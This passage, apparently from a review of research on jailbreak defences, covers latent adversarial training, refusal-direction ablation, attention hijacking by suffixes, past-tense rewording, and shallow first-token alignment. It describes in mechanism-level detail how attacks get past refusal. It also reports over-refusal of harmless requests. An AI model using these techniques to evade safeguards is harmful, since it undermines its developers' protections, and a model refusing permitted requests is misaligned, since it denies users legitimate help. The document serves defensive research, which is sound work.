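Latent adversarial training keeps R2D2's contest between attacker and model but moves it inside the network. The attacker doesn't search for a prompt. It adds a small change, $\delta$, directly to the model's internal activations. In the targeted version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the attacker looks for the change, up to a fixed size $\epsilon$, that makes a given harmful answer $r$ likely and a given refusal $c$ unlikely:

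$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; -\log P(r \mid h+\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid h+\delta)\big)$$

The model then trains on the same formula with $r$ and $c$ swapped, so that it learns to refuse even with the change in place. This is meant to protect against many different prompts at once, on the assumption that they disturb the activations in similar ways. The method also takes little compute, because the attacker can follow gradients directly instead of testing one token after another. On Llama 2 7B, it needed less than 1/700 as many passes through the network as R2D2's method.

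Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B under five attacks and plain requests, comparing ordinary refusal training with a version that added changes to the input embeddings and to four internal layers. The modified training did at least as well on every test. Ordinary refusal training cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and the modified training cut it to 0.9%. Prefilling's success rate fell from 48.8% to 13.5% and 6.8%, respectively.

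PAIR's success rate, by contrast, rose from 8.9% to 14.3% after ordinary refusal training and fell only with the latent version, to 3.3%. Training on plain requests may have made the model weaker against reworded ones. The evidence for this is weak, because PAIR's success rate against the original model is 54.0% instead of 8.9% when scored by HarmBench's judge, and a rise of five points could easily depend on the judge.

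In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four existing latent defences on three models and found a larger gap. They report the mean StrongREJECT score out of 100, not an ASR. On Qwen2.5-7B, the targeted method reduced the score by 86% under GCG and 48% under TAP, but by only 15% under CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks. None of the four defences reduced the CodeChameleon score by more than 19% on any of the models.

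Their explanation is that these methods practise on one kind of failure at a time, usually direct compliance. Their alternative has no target answer and learns many changes together. It adds each change at an early layer and measures the average shift, $c_k$, that change $k$ causes at a deeper layer. It then maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C$ whose columns are those shifts, which satisfies

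$$\lVert C \rVert_* \le \sum_k \lVert c_k \rVert_2$$

The two sides are equal only if all the shifts are at right angles to each other. Two shifts of length 1 have a score of 2 if they are at right angles and about 1.4 if they are identical, so the method favours changes with different effects. Some of the learned changes made the model answer in code, in other languages or while playing a role.

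Training the model to refuse under all of the changes cut CodeChameleon's score by 63% to 73%. Of the five defences, the new one also had the lowest score under every attack on Qwen and Mistral, and under every attack except the few-shot one on Llama 3. Chen and colleagues credit the variety of the changes, because the 64 most dissimilar ones worked as well as all 512. Variety is a plausible cause, but they compared those 64 with a single targeted change rather than with 64 similar ones, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the number of changes.

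### TRACE: from single prompts to conversations

The defences above deal mostly with single prompts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, asked whether training on single prompts alone can protect a model in multi-turn conversations. They used 400 single-turn examples, each with a harmful request, a safe response and a harmful response.

TRACE's main change is to give the tokens of a safe response different weights. For each token, it compares the original model with a copy whose ability to refuse has been removed. If $r_j$ is the difference between their log-probabilities for token $j$, the token's weight depends on

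$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the main version. In a refusal that begins "I cannot help", the two models differ most at "cannot", but the formula passes some of the credit back to "I", where the response begins to turn towards refusal. In the harmful response, the method picks a few positions where the model has become more likely than the original to produce the harmful text, and pushes down both that token and its likely substitutes. A penalty on large gradients limits the damage to the model's other abilities.

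| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen-3.5-9B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.0% → 31.3% | 66.7% → 28.7% |
| ActorAttack | 58.2% → 22.1% | 46.3% → 16.8% |
| Replayed human conversations | 68.0% → 22.8% | 63.7% → 17.1% |
| SafeDialBench | 43.4% → 17.6% | 25.2% → 14.6% |
| STAR | 61.3% → 43.3% | 64.0% → 24.7% |
| RACE | 40.4% → 18.9% | 34.2% → 12.7% |
| XTeaming | 91.8% → 34.0% | 95.0% → 76.7% |
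| GCG (single-turn) | 18.6% → 3.3% | 7.0% → 0.0% |
| AutoDAN (single-turn) | 2.5% → 0.0% | 5.8% → 0.0% |

Every rate fell, so single-turn training can help defend against multi-turn attacks. The training method seems to matter more than the data. On Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE lowered the mean success rate of the multi-turn attacks to 27.1%, while seven other methods trained on the same 400 examples left it between 58.9% and 61.7%, close to its starting value. Without the token weights, TRACE lowered it only to 50.4%. The near-zero rates for GCG and AutoDAN are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because both tests used ready-made prompts and didn't attack the trained models directly.

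The same training also left Llama and Qwen ranked in opposite orders under two attacks, XTeaming and STAR. Before training, they were within about three points of each other under both. Afterwards, Llama was 43 points more robust than Qwen under XTeaming but 19 points less robust under STAR. Li and colleagues chose their settings using Llama, which may have favoured it, but that wouldn't explain Qwen's lead under STAR. The figures average five runs, so the differences are unlikely to be due to luck. However, only one judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored these two attacks.

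TRACE has the lowest ASR of all the methods under each of the seven multi-turn attacks on each of five models, but the comparisons with its rivals need some caution because the published tables appear to contain copying errors. The tables repeat several of the rivals' figures exactly from one model to another, and they list the same seven starting rates for Qwen-3.5-27B as for Llama-3.1-8B. Those rates fit the rest of the Llama results, so the Qwen row is probably the wrong one.

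Li and colleagues also derive a condition for this kind of transfer. The expected number of harmful replies in a conversation, $R$, satisfies

$$R \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right] B + L$$

Here $B$ is the original model's risk in the same conversations, and $\rho$ is the share of that risk that arises in situations matching a training example. Training cuts the chance of harmful tokens in those examples by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$, $\varepsilon$ measures how much a conversation differs from the matching example, and $L$ is any risk the training adds elsewhere. With $\rho = 0.8$, $\Delta = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $L = 0$, the limit falls to about half of $B$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the limit doesn't fall at all, so the same training guarantees no reduction in risk for conversations that differ that much from its examples.

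### Requests in the past tense

Even a simple new attack can fall outside the training data. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. According to a GPT-4 judge, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. Repetition explains only part of this, since a single rewording succeeded 57% of the time. Of the eight models in the main test, the attack succeeded least often on Llama 3 8B (27%) and most often on R2D2 (98%). Under a stricter judge, however, R2D2's rate was 56%, lower than GPT-4o's.

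GPT-3.5 Turbo is more vulnerable than GPT-4o to GCG but less vulnerable to past-tense rewording. GCG suffixes made on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 1% against GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording, scored by the same judge, succeeded on 47% against GPT-3.5 and 65% against GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this as a sign that developers fix known attacks while new ones still work. GPT-3.5 is probably similar to Vicuna, which may partly explain why the suffixes work on it, but not why past-tense rewording works on GPT-4o.

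Future-tense versions worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data may contain more harmful requests about the future, or the models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. The researchers didn't test either explanation. They also note that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages, which makes its failure when the tense changes harder to predict.

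Training a model to refuse past-tense requests can protect it against new ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with refusals to past-tense versions of 50 requests, then tested it on past-tense versions of 50 others. When refusals made up 2% of the data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and the model refused 6% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. With 5% refusals, the success rate was zero, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests, and with 30% it refused 61%. The test requests were reworded in the same way as the training requests, so the result isn't evidence of protection against any other kind of rewording.

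### Training models to reason about safety

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it responds, which might help it recognise a harmful request in any wording. OpenAI trained its o1 models this way, but in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests past-tense rewording succeeded on 84% of requests against o1-mini and 78% against o1-preview. The answers were often less specific than those of other models. In the successful cases, the model typically noted in its summarised reasoning that the request might be harmful, then answered because the question was historical.

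*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between recognising harm and refusing. Open reasoning models identified harmful requests almost perfectly when asked to classify them, but complied with most of them. The researchers attribute this to a pattern the models learn from maths and coding, of understanding the problem and then solving it. Their method, AltTrain, adds a step in which the model judges whether the request is harmful, then either stops or solves it. They fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, about 900 of them harmful.

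The table gives their results for an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. STAR-1 is a training set of similar size that follows the deliberative approach. Direct refusal replaces the reasoning with a one-line decision not to answer.

| Test | No safety training | Direct refusal | STAR-1 | AltTrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 74% | 7% | 12% | 0% |
| GCG | 72% | 6% | 7% | 2% |
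| PAIR | 98.4% | 14.1% | 32.8% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreaks modelled on real users' | 90.8% | 18.0% | 42.0% | 21.2% |

STAR-1 and AltTrain are both much weaker against jailbreaks modelled on those of real users than against GCG. R2D2 shows a similar pattern, which could be a side effect of training on GCG, but neither STAR-1 nor AltTrain used GCG in training. Safety training in general seems to defend less well against persuasive or disguised language than against GCG.

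Reasoning doesn't always help, either. On the seven-billion-parameter version, direct refusal is more robust than AltTrain, with attack success rates of 4.7% versus 23.4% under PAIR and 14.4% versus 36.8% under the user-style jailbreaks. But direct refusal also lowers the average score on maths and coding from 72.6% to 55.8%, while AltTrain lowers it only to 69.5%. Averaged over several models, Crescendo succeeds 52.5% of the time without safety training, 22.5% with STAR-1 and 15% with AltTrain.

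### What broader robustness costs

Few of these defences clearly made a model weaker against one attack while strengthening it against another. Even R2D2 has a lower ASR than Zephyr in every column. But the size of the improvement varies between attacks enough to reverse rankings, as it did for R2D2. Rerouting, the target-free latent method and TRACE protect more broadly because their smallest improvements are larger.

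The defences' effects on over-refusal are hard to compare because the researchers used different tests. WildChat consists of real conversations with chatbots, while OR-Bench and XSTest use harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Defence | Harmless prompts refused, before and after | Ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting, Llama 3 8B | 2.2% → 6.2% (WildChat) | 8.05 → 8.00 (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
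| Targeted latent training, Llama 3 8B | 10.0% → 38.4% (OR-Bench) | 63.9% → 61.9% (three academic tests) |
| Target-free latent training, Llama 3 8B | 10.0% → 19.5% (OR-Bench) | 63.9% → 63.1% (same tests) |
| TRACE, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5% → 17.2% (XSTest) | 67.8% → 66.7% (MMLU) |
| AltTrain, R1-8B | 0.4% → 14.0% (XSTest) | 58.1% → 59.8% (maths and coding) |

R2D2 scores 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Mazeika and colleagues give 6.5 for the comparable Mistral 7B Instruct, but Zou and colleagues give 7.6, so R2D2 could have lost a little ability or a lot. The target-free method's result on OR-Bench may overstate its performance, because Chen and colleagues also trained on other prompts from that benchmark.

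These increases may mean that a broad defence has simply made the model refuse more requests of every kind. When In and colleagues included no harmless examples among AltTrain's 1,000, the R1-8B model complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests but refused 84.8% of harmless ones. With 500 harmless examples, it refused almost no harmless requests but complied with 73.8% of harmful ones.

A general increase in refusals can't explain all of the improvement, however. When In and colleagues enlarged the training set to 3,000 examples, the same model refused only 2.4% of harmless requests and complied with only 4.7% of harmful ones. Rerouting cut PAIR's success rate on Mistral from 69.5% to 23.3%, while refusals on WildChat rose only from 2.0% to 3.4%. Refusing more often also isn't enough to give broad protection. Targeted latent training made Llama 3 refuse 38% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts,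 but CodeChameleon's score against it fell only from 22.3 to 19.2.

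## Model internals: how different attacks get past refusal

Targeted latent training protected Llama 3 well against GCG but hardly at all against CodeChameleon, possibly because the two attacks get past refusal in different ways inside the model. Researchers can check this on open-weight models by reading and changing the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the reply.

### Reading and changing activations

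Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden activation, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, each list contains 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A property of the text, such as its language or harmfulness, often corresponds to a direction in that space.

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over two sets of prompts and subtract. For a harmful set $H$ and a harmless set $S$,

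$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token. Researchers can then add $r$ to the activations while the model runs, or remove it. Removal deletes whatever part of the activation lies along $r$:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

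A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the same activations. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it, so probe results are correlational. Interventions give causal evidence because the researcher changes only the activation and checks whether the reply changes. But even if a direction controls refusal, a particular attack may work through a different mechanism.

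### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most other abilities, though it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test that includes common misconceptions.

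With each model's default system prompt, removing the direction succeeded on 79.2% of 159 HarmBench requests for Qwen 7B but only 22.6% for Llama 2 7B. Without the system prompt, the rates were 74.8% and 79.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Llama 2's much greater robustness in this test therefore depended on its system prompt, which seems to support refusal in a way that removing one direction doesn't fully disable. Arditi and colleagues think the prompt's wording only partly explains the difference, and that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

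Other directions can control refusal too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions that controlled refusal while leaving harmless answers alone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of them. A cone consists of every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

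of $N$ directions at right angles to each other, leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers, so the researchers also looked for directions that stay unaffected when another is removed. They found several of these as well, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism. The directions found by gradients also did about 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average, so the simple difference of averages probably mixes refusal with something else.

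*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mixture. It compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of tasks the model can't do and of requests that lack necessary details. Each kind has its own direction, and those for safety and content policy are closer to each other than to the rest. But adding any of the directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core of features, while the features specific to each kind mainly affect the style of the refusal.

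### Harmfulness and refusal as separate representations

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at different tokens. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that end the user's turn, grouped by whether the model refused.

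To test this causally, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each harmless instruction whether the instruction could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, although either can make a model refuse a harmless request.

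The second result is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may just make the model produce words typical of refusals. "No" is one of those words, so the direction could produce that answer whatever the model's assessment was.

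If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, an attack could succeed by making the request look harmless, by weakening the link between the two representations, or by doing both.

### Suffix attacks and attention

The strongest causal evidence about any attack family concerns gradient-based suffixes. Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests. Without a suffix, or with a random one of the same length, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like those for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another.)

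The earlier analysis covered only one suffix on one small model, which is thin evidence. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) repeated it on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the fixed tokens just before the reply, which consistently made the attacks fail. Blocking the flow from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally.

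They also tested the reverse by copying the attention output at those fixed tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. Across 300 such pairs, most of the failed attacks then succeeded. This route is therefore necessary for GCG on this model and usually sufficient.

To see whether other prompts work the same way, the researchers measured how much of the attention output at the last prompt token came from the suffix:

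$$D = \frac{\langle Y_{\text{suffix}},\, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

Here $Y$ is the whole attention output in one layer and $Y_{\text{suffix}}$ is the suffix's contribution. The scores of all tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as five other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak that demands a cooperative opening. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher scores.

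The handwritten jailbreak's lower score suggests that it gets past refusal differently. This could help explain why R2D2 resists GCG so much better than it resists TAP, since TAP rewrites the whole request and has no separate suffix to draw attention away from the request. Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't test R2D2 or TAP, so the connection is only a guess.

### Personas, rewording and code

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three other kinds of attack within the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR rewords the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as code. For successful prompts from each attack, the researchers measured how far the activations pointed along the harmfulness and refusal directions. The table shows the pattern for Llama, and Qwen's was similar.

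| Attack | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weak |

These results suggest that the three attacks exploit different failures. Llama still represented the request as harmful when the attack used a persona, but didn't refuse it, while it represented a request disguised in code much like a harmless one.

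PAIR is an exception to Chua and colleagues' conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. In their measurements, PAIR's prompts activate that direction and the model answers anyway. Either activating the direction at the measured layer isn't enough to cause a refusal, or the activation also reflects something else in PAIR's prompts. The measurements are correlational, so they can't show which explanation is right.

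The researchers also argue that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it missed the harm in the prompt. However, they defined harmfulness during the reply by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so a new harmful reply would probably resemble the earlier harmful ones because of its content, whether or not the model recognised the harm. The claim is weakest for CodeAttack, because the researchers describe its replies as separate from harmless text in one place and grouped with it in another.

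As a partial causal test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to activate both directions together on harmful text. PAIR's success rate fell from 47.0% to 6.0%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%, as would be expected if CodeAttack leaves little harmfulness signal to strengthen. However, ordinary refusal training on the same examples produced a similar pattern. It reduced PAIR's success rate to 4.7% and left CodeAttack's at 45.5%, so the uneven protection doesn't depend on linking the two directions. On Llama 3.1 70B, the linked training cut CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, so the weakness may be easier to reduce in larger models.

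Other evidence on persuasion conflicts with the PAIR result. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the model's internal representation of harmfulness. On Qwen2, it classified 75% of persuasive jailbreak prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for the classifier Llama Guard 3. The model must still have represented most of those prompts as harmful. Both findings could be right, because the two teams tested different attacks on different models, and persuasion attacks may not all work through the same internal mechanism.

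Personas in the system prompt can also change refusal. Park and colleagues used activations from before the reply to learn an axis that separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones. Across the default state and five personalities, a model's average position on this axis correlated with its ASR at 0.94. That correlation uses only six points, and the researchers had fitted the axis to prompts from the same six states. The positions still tracked ASR closely on held-out prompts, which makes the result more convincing, but the researchers didn't show that moving a model along the axis changes its robustness.

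### Many-shot attacks

In many-shot attacks, each added example seems to move the model a little further from refusal. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that the activation for the final request drifts away from the region associated with refusal as the number of harmful examples grows. The paper compares this to fine-tuning, with the prompt's examples acting as training data. A gradual drift would fit the power law that Anil and colleagues found and Ackerman and Panickssery replicated on Llama 3.1 8B.

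The paper's defence adds one fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt, which substantially lowers the attack's success rate. This supports the idea that examples can push the model in either direction, but it doesn't test the drift directly, because an added example changes much more than the position of one activation. A drift caused by harmful examples also doesn't easily explain why harmless examples worked at least as well on the Llama models that Kim and colleagues tested.

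### Hidden states over a conversation

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that these attacks do not work by keeping the harm hidden, even though each message may look harmless by itself. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each turn, they used 100 pairs of goals matched by topic to look for a direction that separated conversations with harmful goals from those with harmless goals, then tested it on 100 other goals.

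Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they went on, especially under Crescendo and ActorAttack. The separation was clearest when the model had the full conversation, and generally weaker when the researchers removed earlier turns or merged everything into one message. The harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the model represents the conversation as increasingly harmful but doesn't turn this into a refusal.

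This is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation for the rising separation. Later messages in an attack tend to be more explicit, as the researchers note, so a probe can more easily distinguish them from harmless ones. The probe may also partly detect the style of an attack, since the harmful conversations were attacks and the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and recommend interventions as the next step.

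Each attack also had its own harmfulness direction. The directions for Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most similar, while X-Teaming's was nearly perpendicular to both. A direction learned from one attack still transferred moderately well to another, and transfer was best between Crescendo and ActorAttack. Multi-turn attacks therefore seem to be partly similar in the model's internals.

Husieva and Alvarez also describe an earlier study by Bullwinkel and colleagues that seems to conflict with their finding. In five handmade Crescendo attacks on Llama 3 8B, the model's representation of its own reply moved towards the harmless region as turns accumulated. However, the two studies measured different tokens, and Bullwinkel and colleagues defined "harmless" from single-turn prompts. A conversation could count as harmless by that definition and still be easy to identify with a direction learned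 from conversations. If so, a defence that learns harmful states from single-turn text could miss the same content later in a conversation. This may partly explain why human red teamers broke the rerouted Llama 3 so often.

### Comparing many attacks in the same model

Two larger comparisons reach nearly opposite conclusions. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 kinds of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each effective kind, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the model's activations with and without the jailbreak. Most cosine similarities between these vectors were 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

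Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector while the model processed previously successful jailbreaks of every kind. The average success rate fell from 100% to under 14% for every vector and model, and usually to under 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the rate between 57% and 71%. Even the vector from GCG's unreadable suffixes stopped all the jailbreaks tested on three of the models. They take this as a sign of a shared mechanism.

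The experiment shows that one change can restore refusal against very different attacks, but not that those attacks removed refusal in the same way. If each vector contains some movement away from refusal, subtracting the vector pushes the model back towards refusal, and a strong enough push would probably stop most attacks however they worked.

These models also had no stable ranking, despite a shared component. AIM, a role-play attack, succeeded on 96.6% of requests against Vicuna 13B and 68.5% against MPT 7B. An attack that places the request among several poems and other writing tasks succeeded on 32.7% against Vicuna and 63.1% against MPT. The models swap ranks, and the gaps of 28 and 30 points are far above the margin of about five. Loss of perceived harmfulness doesn't explain the swap. The writing-task attack was among those that reduced it most, and the reductions were generally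 largest in Vicuna and smallest in MPT, yet the attack worked better on MPT. Across attacks, Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much an attack reduced perceived harmfulness and how often it succeeded.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found less in common between attacks. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attacks and trained probes on five open models to predict which attempts would succeed. On new prompts from attacks in the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained new probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy on the tenth attack averaged below 70% in most cases and was often worse than guessing. The probes carried over better only on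 a Mistral model without explicit safety training.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but their probes' poor results on unseen attacks have another possible explanation. Success rates varied widely between attacks, from a median of 4% to a maximum of 40% on Llama 3.1 8B, for instance. A probe could therefore do well on known attacks by recognizing the attack and predicting its usual result. It would then fail on a new attack even if all the attacks worked the same way. The researchers also accept that there might be a universal feature their probes couldn't detect.

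They tested causation by using the probes to change activations in the middle of each model. Changes guided by non-linear probes raised or lowered compliance more than those guided by linear ones, so the probes had found something that affects behaviour. But because the test used 100 plain harmful requests with no jailbreaks, it can't show that each attack relies on its own features.

*JailbreakLens* (2024) reports results that fall between these two. It finds that all the attacks it compares weaken the components that support refusal and strengthen those that support agreement, but to different degrees. In one layer, ReNeLLM suppressed refusal most, followed by DeepInception, CodeChameleon and GCG, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer still increased it. The key attention heads were largely the same in Llama and Vicuna, yet Llama 2 is far more robust than Vicuna under most attacks. Knowing where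 refusal takes place in a model therefore does little to predict how well it holds up.

### One bottleneck or many failures

Every successful jailbreak ends with the model answering instead of refusing, so it isn't surprising that successful attacks look somewhat alike near that point. It is harder to determine whether they all exploit the same weakness.

Suppose a model refuses a request unless an attack lowers its refusal signal by more than some margin. If each attack lowered the signal by the same amount in two models, any attack that overcame the larger margin would also overcome the smaller one. A model with the larger margin on every request would then be at least as robust against every attack, and the two could never swap ranks. Large reversals in rank therefore imply that the size of the drop depends on the combination of attack and model, or that some attacks work without lowering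 the refusal signal.

The evidence suggests that attacks get past refusal in different ways. Suffixes weaken the request's influence on the last tokens before the reply. Personas seem to suppress refusal even though the model still recognizes the request as harmful, while code can also keep the model from recognizing the harm. Safety training could therefore block one kind of attack without blocking the others. But pushing a model back towards refusal works against many attacks, so they probably have some mechanism in common.

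However, the attacks don't seem to converge on a single direction. PAIR succeeded while the refusal direction was active, and Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines prefilled replies in one model with 1.5 billion parameters. In that model, restoring the full internal state of a refusal early in the reply brought refusal back much more effectively than changing one direction did.

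A better test would take two models whose robustness ranking reverses between two attacks, where the reversal is large and well supported, as with R2D2 and Llama 2 7B, and intervene on the same internal signals in both models under both attacks. None of these studies did that. Most compared attacks within each model, which helps explain why an attack works but not why one model resists it better than another.

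The studies also provide little evidence about the strongest current models. Outside researchers can't repeat this work on Claude, GPT or Gemini because their weights aren't public. Most of the models studied have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest have about 70 billion. Newer papers still use small models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) applies the refusal-direction method to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Models that reason at length before answering may also settle on a refusal during that reasoning, well after the prompt tokens that most of these studies measured.

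## Theories of why safety training generalizes unevenly

Studies of model internals describe what fails during a jailbreak, but not why safety training does not fix that weakness. The main explanations concern conflicts between training goals, gaps in the safety examples, and how much of the reply the training changes. They predict different model rankings.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

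In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives, which arise because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can make a refusal less likely by writing a prompt in which refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text.

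Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to read an encoding during pretraining and follow instructions written in it, even though its safety examples contain no encoded text. It then answers an encoded harmful request as it would any other.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods on 32 harmful requests and labelled the responses by hand. One attack gave GPT-4 rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and it succeeded on 25% of requests. When the rules were reversed, the attack never succeeded. The content of the rules therefore mattered, as the theory of competing objectives would predict.

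| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (role play) | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Standard text encoding | 3% | 34% | 38% |

GPT-4 is more robust than GPT-3.5 against AIM but less robust against the encoding, and both gaps exceed the margin of error for 32 requests. However, GPT-3.5 didn't refuse the encoded requests. About 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

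Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. It also refused a harmless request in the same format, so it seems to have learned to refuse the format itself as well as harmful content. But at least one of the other attacks succeeded on each of the 32 harmful requests.

If competing objectives were the whole explanation, and each developer set a single balance between helping and refusing, models would rank in roughly the same order of robustness under every attack that exploits this balance. The more robust models would also refuse more harmless requests. Mismatched generalization predicts that two models' ranking will reverse wherever their developers' safety data cover different formats, or where only one of the models can read the attack's format.

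Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem, because the conflict between objectives is part of the training method and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover. However, Panfilov and colleagues later found that more capable models were generally harder to break with four common attacks. Developers seem to have improved safety training fast enough to outweigh these problems, at least for those attacks.

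Mismatched generalization is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders rarely know what the safety training data contain. Researchers who infer a gap in the data from an attack's success can't then use that gap to explain the success. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to define the two failure modes more precisely by linking them to the domains of language that training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine several techniques, but such combinations can also increase the conflict between competing objectives.

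### Refusal that depends on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They call this shallow alignment. If $h$ is a harmful answer to request $x$ and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training lowers the chance that a model begins its response with a compliant token to 0.1%, but the model still has a 90% chance of giving the harmful answer after that token. The overall probability of the harmful answer is then 0.09%. If an attacker forces the first token, that probability rises to 90%.

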